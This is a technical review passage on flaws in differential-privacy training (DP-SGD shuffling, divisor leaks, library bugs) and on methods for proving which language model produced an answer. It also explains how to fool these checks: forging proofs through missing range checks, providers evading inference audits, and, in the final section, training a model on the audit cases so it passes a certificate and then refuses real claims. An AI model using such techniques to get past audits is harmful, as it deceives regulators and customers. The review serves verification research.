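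Developers use values of ε such as 8, even though that sounds like no protection at all, because the noise needed for a smaller ε makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best private model with ε around 1 labelled 60% of the photographs correctly, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

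The term δ allows for rare failures. Suppose a procedure publishes each record in full with probability 10⁻⁵ and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, yet on a million records it would expose about ten people. So δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under the add/remove definition, one dataset has an extra record, so the number of records is private. Under the replace-one definition, both datasets have the same size, which can be public. The replace-one definition typically needs about twice as much noise, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another.

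Two kinds of theorem make the definition practical. The post-processing theorem shows that further computation on a private result cannot make it less private, provided the computation does not use the original data again. Composition theorems combine the guarantees of several releases into one, which developers calculate with programs called accountants.

### DP-SGD step by step

The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training repeats one step thousands of times. The software takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for each record, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describes how the error on that record changes with each parameter. DP-SGD changes this step, and each part of the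 privacy proof depends on a different change.

The software first draws the batch by including each record with probability *q*, independently of the others (this is called Poisson sampling). If *q* is 1 in 200, a given person's record is used in one of every 200 steps on average, and an observer does not know which ones. This uncertainty makes it possible to prove a much smaller ε than the noise alone would justify.

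Next, the software clips each gradient *g* to a maximum length *C* by computing *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*). With *C* = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). After clipping, adding any one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most *C*. This bound is the sensitivity used in the proof, which is the most that one record can change the sum before noise is added.

The software then sums the clipped gradients and adds to each coordinate a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*. To tell whether a particular record is in the training data, an observer who knows all the other records must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. With σ = 1, the best possible guess is right 69% of the time if the record is certain to be in the batch. If the record's chance of being in the batch, *q*, is 1 in 200,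 the best possible guess is right about 50.1% of the time.

Finally, the software divides the noisy sum by a batch size, multiplies it by a learning rate and updates the parameters. The proof treats this as post-processing, which is correct only if the batch size and the learning rate do not depend on private data. The accountant then combines the guarantees for all the steps, assuming the observer sees the model after each one.

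### Shuffled batches

Most training software shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order, rather than drawing records independently. Independent sampling requires random access, which is slow on a large dataset, and produces batches of varying size, which many machine-learning systems handle badly. Developers commonly shuffle but report the ε for independent sampling. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016, and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

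In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the privacy guarantee can weaken when shuffling replaces independent sampling. They considered 10,000 steps making up one pass through the data, with δ = 10⁻⁶. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for independent sampling but above 10.994 for shuffling, which raises the permitted factor from about 7 to almost 60,000. Taking the records in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this setting. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for independent sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

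Shuffling and independent sampling differ in what other people's records reveal about the target. Suppose each gradient is a single number, every record except the target's contributes −1, and each batch holds 100 records. Before noise is added, every batch without the target sums to exactly −100. The target's batch sums to −98 if the target contributes +1, and to −99 if a blank record contributing nothing replaces it. An observer can look for the sum that stands out and so partly undo the shuffle. Under independent sampling, the other records in a batch carry no information about whether the target is also there.

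Chua and colleagues also prove that shuffling is not always worse, since independent sampling has the larger δ when ε is large enough. But a developer who reports an ε of 2 for a shuffled run may be wrong by a wide margin.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage by auditing. An auditor runs a procedure many times, sometimes with a chosen record and sometimes without, and guesses from each result whether the record was included. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the rate of correct detections can't exceed e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. If the auditor detects the record in 30% of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, then ε must be at least about ln 30, or 3.4. An audit therefore gives a lower limit on the true ε, which auditors calculate using confidence intervals to allow for chance.

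Annamalai and colleagues found a substantial gap in about two thirds of the 101 combinations of settings they took from two earlier papers on private image classifiers and language models. The table lists the largest gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
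| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These figures come from a simplified mechanism run with the published settings, and they assume an adversary who controls every gradient. The original models may not leak this much to any adversary. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a small image classifier and let the adversary insert only the target's gradient and one other in each batch. For a claimed ε of 1.0, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 records and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

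Some software shuffles the data incompletely, either by shuffling only within a small buffer or by cutting the data into batches first and then shuffling the batches. For a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured ε was 0.09 with a full shuffle, 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 out of 10,000 records, and 1.00 with whole batches shuffled. About 290 public code files batched the data before shuffling, against roughly 10,800 with the right order. Those 290 files belonged to non-private training projects, where the mistake does no harm to privacy, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

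### Dividing by the number of records

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division in the last step of DP-SGD can weaken the guarantee. This is because the usual divisor is the expected batch size *Nq*, where *N* is the number of training records, and *N* is private under the add/remove definition.

If a dataset has 100 records and every record enters every batch, then *q* = 1 and the divisor is *N*, so the noise in the update has a standard deviation of σ*C*/100. With one more record it is σ*C*/101, about 1% smaller. An observer who knows the first 100 records can subtract their contribution and measure the spread of what remains. Each parameter gives one sample of the noise, and estimating a spread from *n* samples leaves a relative error of about 1/√(2*n*), so the 1% difference becomes easier to detect as the model grows.

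| Parameters | Typical error of the estimate | Size of the 1% difference, in such errors | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 1 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 14 | practically all |

At 5,000 parameters, the noise scale alone reveals as much about the extra record as DP-SGD with σ = 1 was supposed to allow in total. At a million parameters, it reveals whether the record was included in a single step. Increasing σ does not help, because it widens the noise by the same factor with and without the record. The usual proof does not cover this leak because it applies only to the sum before division, where the number of parameters makes no difference.

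The division also allows an extra gradient pointing in the opposite direction to the other hundred to move the average by up to 1.98/σ standard deviations, compared with 1/σ for the undivided sum.

Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five records, and all four methods leaked more than claimed. These dataset sizes are extreme, as is the noise level of σ = 10, which makes the claimed guarantee look especially strong. For the full MNIST training set of handwritten digits, the guarantee they could derive was noticeably weaker than the claimed one for three of the four methods. This shows only a potential violation, because the true leakage could be smaller than the derived limit. They prove an actual violation only for *q* = 1.

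That restriction probably matters less than it seems to. At lower sampling rates, the observer doesn't know whose gradients to subtract, but the gradients of *N* + 1 records span at most *N* + 1 directions, and in every other direction the update contains only noise. Someone who knows the records can therefore still estimate the noise scale if the model has many more parameters than training records. Two of the audited methods have 1,485,217 parameters, so with 60,000 images, over 1.4 million directions are free of gradients. By the table's arithmetic, the difference between 59,999 and 60,000 records is only about 0.03 typical errors per step. It reaches one typical error after roughly 1,300 steps, which at *q* = 0.005 is between six and seven passes through the data.

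This leak reveals the size of the dataset, which many organisations publish anyway, so the practical harm may be small. The theorem's guarantee still fails, because the add/remove definition requires the size to be hidden.

Wang and colleagues traced the divisor through the versions of Opacus.

| Opacus versions | Default divisor |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.13 | number of records in the batch |
| 0.14 and 0.15 | expected batch size, *Nq* |
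| 1.0 to 1.5.4 | *Nq*, rounded down |

(The introduction to the paper dates the rounding to version 1.5, but the paper's table of versions and its audit of version 1.0 put it earlier.)

Because the divisor is rounded down, most changes in *N* do not affect it. With *q* = 0.005, it is 700 for every dataset from 140,000 to 140,199 records and rises to 701 at 140,200. The usual proof applies to two neighbouring datasets within that range. But differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those with 140,199 and 140,200 records, so rounding makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found the same fault independently and noted that a similar report more than two years earlier had not led to a fix. According to Wang and colleagues, that report concerned a small dataset, for which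 Opacus's accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 and an audit measured about 2.5.

Dividing by a public constant instead of *N* removes the loss. If the software always divides by 100, a number its developer chose without looking at the data, the noise has the same scale with and without the extra record. Anyone who had the noisy sum could do this division, so it is post-processing, and the ordinary proof applies again. A badly chosen constant does not weaken privacy, since it only makes the training steps larger or smaller. Opacus 1.5.4 also has an option to leave the sum undivided.

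The constant must replace *N* everywhere, though. If the software fixes a batch size of 50 and computes the sampling probability *q* as 50/*N*, the divisor is constant but *q* depends on private data, while the proof assumes the same *q* for both datasets. Alternatively, developers can adopt the replace-one definition, which makes *N* public, and accept the extra noise.

### Errors in the libraries

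With shuffling and division, the algorithm that people run differs from the one they analyse. Programmers also make ordinary mistakes, which are hard to notice because a program that adds too little noise still produces plausible results. Cebere and colleagues built a tool to find such mistakes, tested 12 open-source libraries with it, and report 13 privacy violations. Their summary table lists 12 problems in eight of the libraries. One of these, an accountant in SmartNoise SQL that overstates the privacy loss, is a bug but not a leak.

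The tool runs a program twice. On the first run, with dataset *D*, it records each call to a noise-adding function, including the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random number generator. On the second run, with a neighbouring dataset *D*′, it intercepts the same calls and returns the recorded outputs. The rest of the program therefore receives the same private results and randomness in both runs. If a value that should not depend on the data still changes, or the program calls the noise functions in a different order, then information about the data has reached the rest of the program without passing through those functions.

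The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function across the two runs. For example, a program might count its records, double the count, and declare a sensitivity of 1. With three records in *D* and four in *D*′, the inputs are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the declared sensitivity is wrong and the noise is too small. Two runs are enough to show this, whereas an audit of the final output might need millions. If the noise functions themselves aren't trusted, the tool can test each one statistically and add up the measured losses.

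One bug was in the covariance function of SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project. The function made a copy of the data with extreme values cut back to the permitted range, and then computed the covariance from the original data instead of the copy. The amount of noise was right for the copy, but a single extreme value in the original could change the result by any amount.

IBM's Diffprivlib had a bug in its linear regression. The noise for one group of terms should depend on the square of the larger of a feature's two bounds, but the code used only the lower bound. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 100, the code therefore computed a sensitivity of zero and added no noise to those terms.

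In both cases the mathematics was right but the program did not follow it. The same happened with one implementation of AIM, an algorithm for generating synthetic data. Cebere and colleagues tested AIM in four libraries and found a fault only in dpmm, which by default read the range of possible values from the private data. One person with an unusually large value could visibly change that range.

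They also tried inputs that are not proper numbers. A common way to clip a value is to test whether it exceeds a limit, but this test is always false for the special value "not a number", so that value can pass through unclipped. Of the libraries they tested, only Google's handled these inputs correctly throughout. Floating-point rounding is another known source of leaks because it can leave traces of the true value in the noise.

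A clean result from the tool proves little, because the tool checks only the pairs of datasets someone supplies and the parts of the program those datasets reach. Cebere and colleagues also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the libraries may contain more.

### How much leaks to a realistic attacker

In one respect the guarantee is stronger than most users need, because it holds against an observer who knows every other record and sees the model after each step. Few real attackers know that much. Annamalai and colleagues also tested an adversary who could insert only the target's gradient. The measured leakage was then below the claimed ε in every setting, even though the software shuffled the records. The adversary could not make the other gradients contrast with the target's, and so could not work out which batch held the target.

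Modi and colleagues point out that earlier audits of DP-SGD came close to the theoretical limit, for example within 30% of it, under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker, so the bound is not generally loose. Some audits came close even when the attacker saw only the final model. The gap seems to depend on what an attacker can see and insert, which a developer can't fully control after releasing a model.

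An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't establish one, because a low measurement can also mean that the audit was poor. Modi and colleagues designed a filter that removes suspicious-looking records during training, and proved that it leaves the theoretical ε unchanged. With the filter, existing audits measured an ε close to zero. They acknowledge that either the filtered training is more private than theory predicts, or the audits miss some of the privacy loss.

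Audits also require a lot of computation. Annamalai and colleagues needed 17 hours on a cluster with four high-end GPUs to make a million observations of the small image classifier. Training a large language model thousands of times is infeasible, so auditors have to use weaker tests or study a simplified mechanism.

### Repairs and what to check

The direct way to close the sampling gap is to sample records independently, as the proof assumes, but random access and varying batch sizes make this difficult to engineer. To avoid random access during training, software can draw all the batches beforehand and store the records in that order. It can also pad small batches to a fixed size with blank records whose gradient is zero. Occasionally a batch will exceed that size, so the privacy accounting must allow for the small chance that the software drops records.

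A developer who prefers to shuffle can instead report the ε for taking the records in a fixed order, which is easy to compute. This ε is also valid for shuffling, because Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. In their example, this means reporting 10.997 rather than 1.96. They also mention DP-FTRL, a training method whose guarantee does not depend on random sampling.

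To prevent coding errors, Cebere and colleagues recommend libraries that are correct by construction, such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics. These let programmers combine only operations that experts have checked. They also handle clipping and calculate the sensitivity automatically, so a programmer can't forget to clip or declare the wrong sensitivity. However, an organisation may have to rewrite much of its existing data processing to use them. Specialised programming languages go further and prove that a program is private before it runs, but few people use them, partly because they are hard to learn and to connect to other software. Where a rewrite is too expensive, an organisation can instead run record-and-replay tests automatically whenever someone changes the code.

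In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. It arranges the things to check in a pyramid, in which each level depends on those below it. At the top are the value of ε and the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee protects a single record or everything that one person contributed. If someone contributed fifty records, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record may allow an ε of 50 for that person.

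The algorithm and its implementation come lower down, where the risks include bugs and leaks through rounding or timing. The base includes the security of the raw data and whom the people in the dataset have to trust. A small ε does not help if an intruder can copy the database. The guidelines also recommend using well-tested libraries rather than new code.

Checking a DP-SGD implementation means finding out how the software formed its batches, whether the accountant assumed the same method, what the software divided by, and which definition of neighbouring datasets the claim uses. An auditor can do this in about an afternoon, but needs the training code, the settings and the exact library version, so a buyer who receives only the finished model and a value of ε can't check any of it.

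## Cryptographic proofs about which model ran and what it does

Customers who use a language model over the internet receive only text, so they can check even less than the buyer of a finished model. The provider may have sent their question to a smaller model, stored the weights (the model's parameters) in fewer bits than advertised, or cut the answer short. Honest providers need checks too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from picking the most likely words, and some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

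Cryptographic proofs let a provider show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Some of them do this without revealing the model.

### From commitment to check

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string computed from them and often some random digits. A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find different weights that match the same string, and hiding if the string reveals nothing about the weights. Someone still has to confirm that the string belongs to the advertised model, because a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong, 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*).

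Software then translates the network into arithmetic constraints, which are equations between whole numbers that should all hold only if the computation is correct. Multiplying by a scale of 256, for example, turns a weight of 0.375 into the whole number 96. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations. For other functions, such as ReLU, the constraints require each input-output pair to appear in a precomputed table.

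While running the model, the provider records the intermediate values. The proof then establishes that the provider holds values that satisfy every equation, given the committed weights, the customer's prompt and the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere only if every equation holds. If even one fails, the polynomial is non-zero at almost every point, so the verifier can test one random point instead of checking each equation and will almost certainly detect the error.

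A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Here, the verifier learns that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer, and nothing else about the weights. Soundness is slightly weaker than for a program that checks mathematical proofs, because a cheating provider could get a false proof accepted by luck or by breaking the underlying cryptography. Designers choose the parameters so that the chance of this is negligible.

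### How a missing check admits a false answer

Proof systems usually calculate modulo a large prime, so numbers start again from zero when they reach it. Suppose the prime is 101, and the network has to divide an intermediate value *v* by ten and drop the remainder. Ordinary division with a remainder does not exist in this arithmetic. Instead, the provider supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, and the constraint requires

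*v* = 10*q* + *r* (modulo 101).

For *v* = 47, the correct values are *q* = 4 and *r* = 7. But *q* = 35 and *r* = 0 also satisfy the equation, because 350 is 3 × 101 + 47. Every *q* has a matching *r*, so a dishonest provider can pick any quotient, do the remaining computation correctly, and satisfy all the equations even if the final answer is false.

Two range checks prevent the forgery by requiring both *q* and *r* to lie between 0 and 9. The right-hand side is then at most 99, which is less than the prime, so only the correct pair satisfies the equation. Checking *r* alone would not be enough, because the forged remainder above is zero, which is within range.

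Every constraint adds to the proving time, so developers have a reason to leave checks out. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that removes only checks that follow from the remaining constraints. The tool removed a quarter of all constraints on average and cut proving time by a third. Removing checks by hand is risky. If *x* + *y* = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, either range check can go, because it follows from the other and the sum. Removing both would admit *x* = 15 and *y* = −5. According to the paper, missing constraints in deployed proof systems have already let attackers forge transactions.

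Large language models put the same arithmetic under strain. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum inside the model can reach half a billion, so each equation comes with proven bounds that keep both sides below the prime. In one test, the verifier rejected a forged proof, then accepted the same proof after Solberg removed a single bound. Another forgery, which a slightly weaker constraint would have let through, changed every token that a small test model generated. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

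The table lookups have a similar problem. The standard method adds up one fraction per lookup, and if the number of times a forbidden value occurs equals the prime, its fractions add up to zero. A proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, far more than the prime, so Solberg splits them into groups of about a billion.

### Served models do not compute an exact function

The constraints describe an exact function of the weights and the prompt. Served models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a version of the model Qwen3 received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

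In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first different token, they soon had little in common, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

Proving an integer version of the model while serving the floating-point version does not work well. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves answers from an integer version of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's first choices, and none matched at every position. A provider who had honestly used the floating-point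 model could not have proved any of those answers under a rule that required an exact match.

### Accepting answers within a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues check a model's output without a cryptographic proof. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on how models choose tokens at random. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number for the random number generator. A verifier who knows the seed can rerun the model with the same noise, so if the claimed model ran correctly, only rounding can make its choice differ from the verifier's.

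The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the finished answer and measures how far each of the provider's tokens fell short of the highest total. If the best token has a total of 12.30, rounding could explain why the provider chose a token with 12.29, but probably not one with 9.00. The verifier averages these shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

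More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish honest answers from those of a model whose weights had been reduced to four bits. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When the honest runs of one model came from two types of GPU, the method had difficulty detecting a small increase in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

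This gives statistical evidence, not a formal guarantee. A change by the provider can go undetected if it affects the scores no more than the differences among the accepted machines do, so accepting more kinds of machine lets more cheating go undetected. The method adds no work for the provider. The verifier has to run the model once over the answer, which is several times faster than generating it. This requires the weights, which customers of a closed model do not have.

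*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for closed models. The provider commits in advance to the full-precision model and, during each request, to the scores it used to pick the tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and later demands proofs for them. Each proof recomputes the full-precision scores for the same sequence of tokens and establishes how far the provider's scores were from them. Using the same tokens prevents one early difference from invalidating the rest of the comparison.

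The guarantee concerns the service as a whole. A provider that deviates on at least 10% of requests should fail the audit with high probability. In a pessimistic example, Guo and colleagues suppose that the check detects only 1% of dishonest answers and never flags an honest one. Each audit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a provider that deviates on 10% of requests, and about 3,000 audits expose it with 95% probability. By the same arithmetic, exposing a provider that deviates on 1% of requests with the same probability would take about 30,000 audits.

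The method slows the service by only about 1% because the auditor checks so few requests. But passing the audit provides almost no evidence about any single answer. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save or make money and can't recognise the auditor. A provider that wanted to deceive one particular customer would probably pass.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third system, separate from Anthropic's FlashProve, which is meant to give a guarantee for each answer from an unmodified floating-point service. The provider serves the answer as usual, then commits to the recorded intermediate results. Some blocks of the computation are then selected at random. The proof recomputes each selected block from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the error that rounding could cause. Since every block starts from recorded inputs, errors do not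 accumulate across blocks.

By default, the guarantee limits the chance of accepting an answer if at least half the computation, weighted by the work it takes, is wrong, or if at least half the tokens break the sampling rule. If half the computation is wrong, a random sample misses the wrong half with probability ½, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows a cheating provider 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the bound to 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

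The default would let a provider replace just under half the tokens of every answer and still pass. Song chose it with cost-cutting in mind, and mixing two models token by token saves little money because both have to stay in memory. It does not protect customers against deliberate tampering, since changing a few words can reverse the meaning of an answer. Song explicitly excludes small-scale tampering from the guarantee, along with shortcuts designed around the proof system's own checks. Song estimates that one such shortcut could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, but nobody has measured how it would affect the answers.

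Song found no false alarms in about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows from five models. The proofs are at an earlier stage. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU, with a permitted failure probability of 2⁻²⁰. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song proved only one component of the full statement, with the relevant weights public.

### Serving an exact integer model

Solberg removes the tolerance by changing the served model. Sable defines an integer version of a language model in which the inputs determine every rounding step, and the provider serves that version. A proof then establishes that the committed integer model produced exactly the given answer from the given prompt. It covers every generated token and the random choices, whose seed depends on a number the customer supplies. It also covers the stopping rule, because otherwise a provider could cut an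 answer short and still prove the part it returned.

The provider therefore can't alter the computation at all, except with a probability that Solberg puts at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. It can still refuse to answer, and if the model samples at random, the provider could keep refusing until the customer's number leads to an answer it likes. The customer also has to see all the text that went into the model, including any hidden instructions from the provider, and get the commitment from a source other than the provider. If the model's weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment.

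Converting a model to integer arithmetic reduces its accuracy and speed. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, while that of a common 8-bit floating-point version was 0.7% higher. The loss looks smaller on practical tasks. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems. When handling 32 requests at once, the integer model generated text at 79% of the speed of the 8-bit version.

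FlashProve also replaces the model with an integer version, but made different compromises.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token) |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
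| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |
| Part of the answer covered by default | all of it | one token |

The two comparisons with ordinary inference use different GPUs and different baseline software, so the ratios do not show which prover is more efficient. Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, though not the model's architecture. It can check every token of an answer, but it applies a looser rule than requiring the model's first choice. According to Solberg, it does not check random sampling or whether the provider cut the answer short.

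FlashProve's developers proved their protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean, where they also wrote a slow verifier and proved it correct. Customers would normally use a faster C++ verifier, which has no such proof but agreed with the slow one on every test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the team's warning that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not all match. The seL4 developers closed this gap between model and code with a refinement proof. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that an observer might also learn about the weights from the time it takes to generate a proof, a risk the prototype does not address.

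Progress has been fast. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. The estimate was too pessimistic because it assumed a separate 803-second proof for each token. A prover who already has the whole answer can check all its tokens in one pass, as Sable does. Sable is also 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, the system behind the estimate.

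### Making inference deterministic

The remaining approach keeps floating-point arithmetic but makes the same request always produce the same answer. One way is to force the GPU to add numbers in the same order however many requests it is processing, but this is slow. Gond and colleagues measured a total of 931 tokens per second for eleven simultaneous requests in normal operation. When one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer, all of them had to use the slower method, and the total fell to about 415.

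LLM-42, their alternative, generates tokens in the fast, unpredictable way and then processes a fixed number of them again before releasing them. Because this second pass always has the same shape, the GPU always adds in the same order. If a token differs, the software discards it and everything after it, then resumes from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The extra work is mainly limited to requests that need reproducible answers, and the second pass is fast because the GPU can process many tokens in parallel.

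LLM-42 guarantees that repeating a request gives the same tokens, provided the model, software and hardware stay the same. This alone doesn't prove which model ran, because a dishonest provider could serve a cheaper model just as consistently. An auditor with the weights and an identical machine could rerun a request and require an exact match, leaving the provider no margin for numerical error to exploit. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they don't have the weights. A cryptographic proof of the same computation would still have to express every floating-point rounding step as constraints on whole numbers.

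### Proving a sample of the computation

An integer model makes proofs possible, and proving only part of its computation reduces the work they require. Lim and Yong divide the computation into chunks and have the provider commit to the values that pass between them. After the provider has committed, a random draw decides which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, to tie the proof to the prompt and the answer.

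For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all, and the proof was 6.8% of the size. Most of the work comes from the weights rather than the tokens, so Lim and Yong also combined twelve requests into a single proof. This took 182 seconds, and they estimate that twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long.

The paper's largest run used Llama-2-70B on a server with two terabytes of memory and no GPU. The prover committed to all 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46 seconds to check without the weights. Two of the five chunks were compulsory and the other three were drawn at random from the remaining 161, so the chance of catching a single false chunk among those 161 was 3/161, or 1.9%. If the same fault recurred in every request, 37 independent audits would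 give an even chance of finding it, and 160 would give a 95% chance.

A single false chunk can matter, because a provider might substitute false values at one point in the computation and process them honestly from there on, so that every later chunk is correct. Lim and Yong use a single bad chunk as the worst case, though they do not claim that every false answer can be produced this way. Random checks also give no protection if the provider can influence which chunks are chosen. If the choice depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can change something, look at the result and try again, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. The random number must therefore come from outside the provider, after it has registered one set of commitments for the request.

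Their work also shows that a valid proof implies little about a model's quality. An early integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it stored some intermediate values in too few bits, yet a commitment to that version would have been just as binding. After the repair, the integer model agreed with the floating-point model's first choice at about 85% of 334,705 positions. The prototype is not zero-knowledge, and its cryptographic parameters are for testing only, because whoever generated them could know a secret that allows forgery.

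Hardware attestation avoids most of this overhead. Some processors can isolate a program from the machine's owner and sign a statement of which code they loaded. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on one type of NVIDIA GPU, compared with a factor of 40 or more for full proofs. The signature is reliable only if the chip works as its manufacturer describes. Song points out that the customer has to trust the manufacturer's secret keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets through physical traces such as timing. If any of these fails, an attacker may be able to produce a valid signature for a computation that never happened.

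### Certificates that a hidden model is accurate or fair

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show how well a model performs on a test. Suppose an insurance company uses a model to approve or refuse claims. A regulator wants to know that the model is accurate, and the company wants to keep it secret. The company commits to the model and proves that the model handles at least 95% of the regulator's test cases correctly. Customers can later demand proofs that the committed model decided their claims.

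*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or private training. Three were vulnerable to attack by a dishonest company. Another three did not fully specify the procedure but allowed for public test data, which would make them vulnerable too. The remaining three resisted the attack, but they certify behaviour only on the cases tested.

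The cryptographic proofs in these schemes are sound, but they show only that the committed model meets the threshold on the test set. The regulator cares about future claims, and good test results are evidence about those only if the company did not build the model around the test cases. A vulnerable scheme does not prevent the company from doing so.

Suppose the company wants to refuse as many claims as possible and learns the 1,000 test cases before it commits. It puts every test case into its training data with the correct decision. It then makes near-copies of each case by moving one feature slightly up or down, and labels the near-copies "refuse". With 20 features, this gives 40 near-copies per case, or 40,000 for all the cases.

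The company trains a decision tree on this data in the ordinary way. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of questions about their features, and training continues until all the cases in each group have the same decision. Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves a claim only if it is almost identical to one of the test cases. The company therefore scores 100% in the audit and refuses almost every real claim. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the company does use the model that passed. The company could also prove that it trained the tree correctly, because it cheated through the data.

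In experiments on six standard datasets, with 1,000 test cases for most of them, the attack produced decision trees with over 99% accuracy in the audit. In one case the accuracy on fresh data was under 30%, which is worse than guessing, because this version of the attack trains the tree to give wrong answers. The attack also worked when the company knew only a small part of the test set. Statistical tests that compare the training data with the test data did not reliably reveal the fraud, because the company can add more copies of the test cases until the averages match. Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

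Fairness certificates failed in a similar way. The measure was demographic parity, here the difference between the rates at which a model gives men and women a favourable decision. The attacker trained decision trees to decide at random on the test cases and by sex everywhere else. The difference was close to zero in the audit and close to one, the largest possible, on other data. An audit that also measured accuracy should catch this version, because random answers to yes-or-no questions are right only about half the time.

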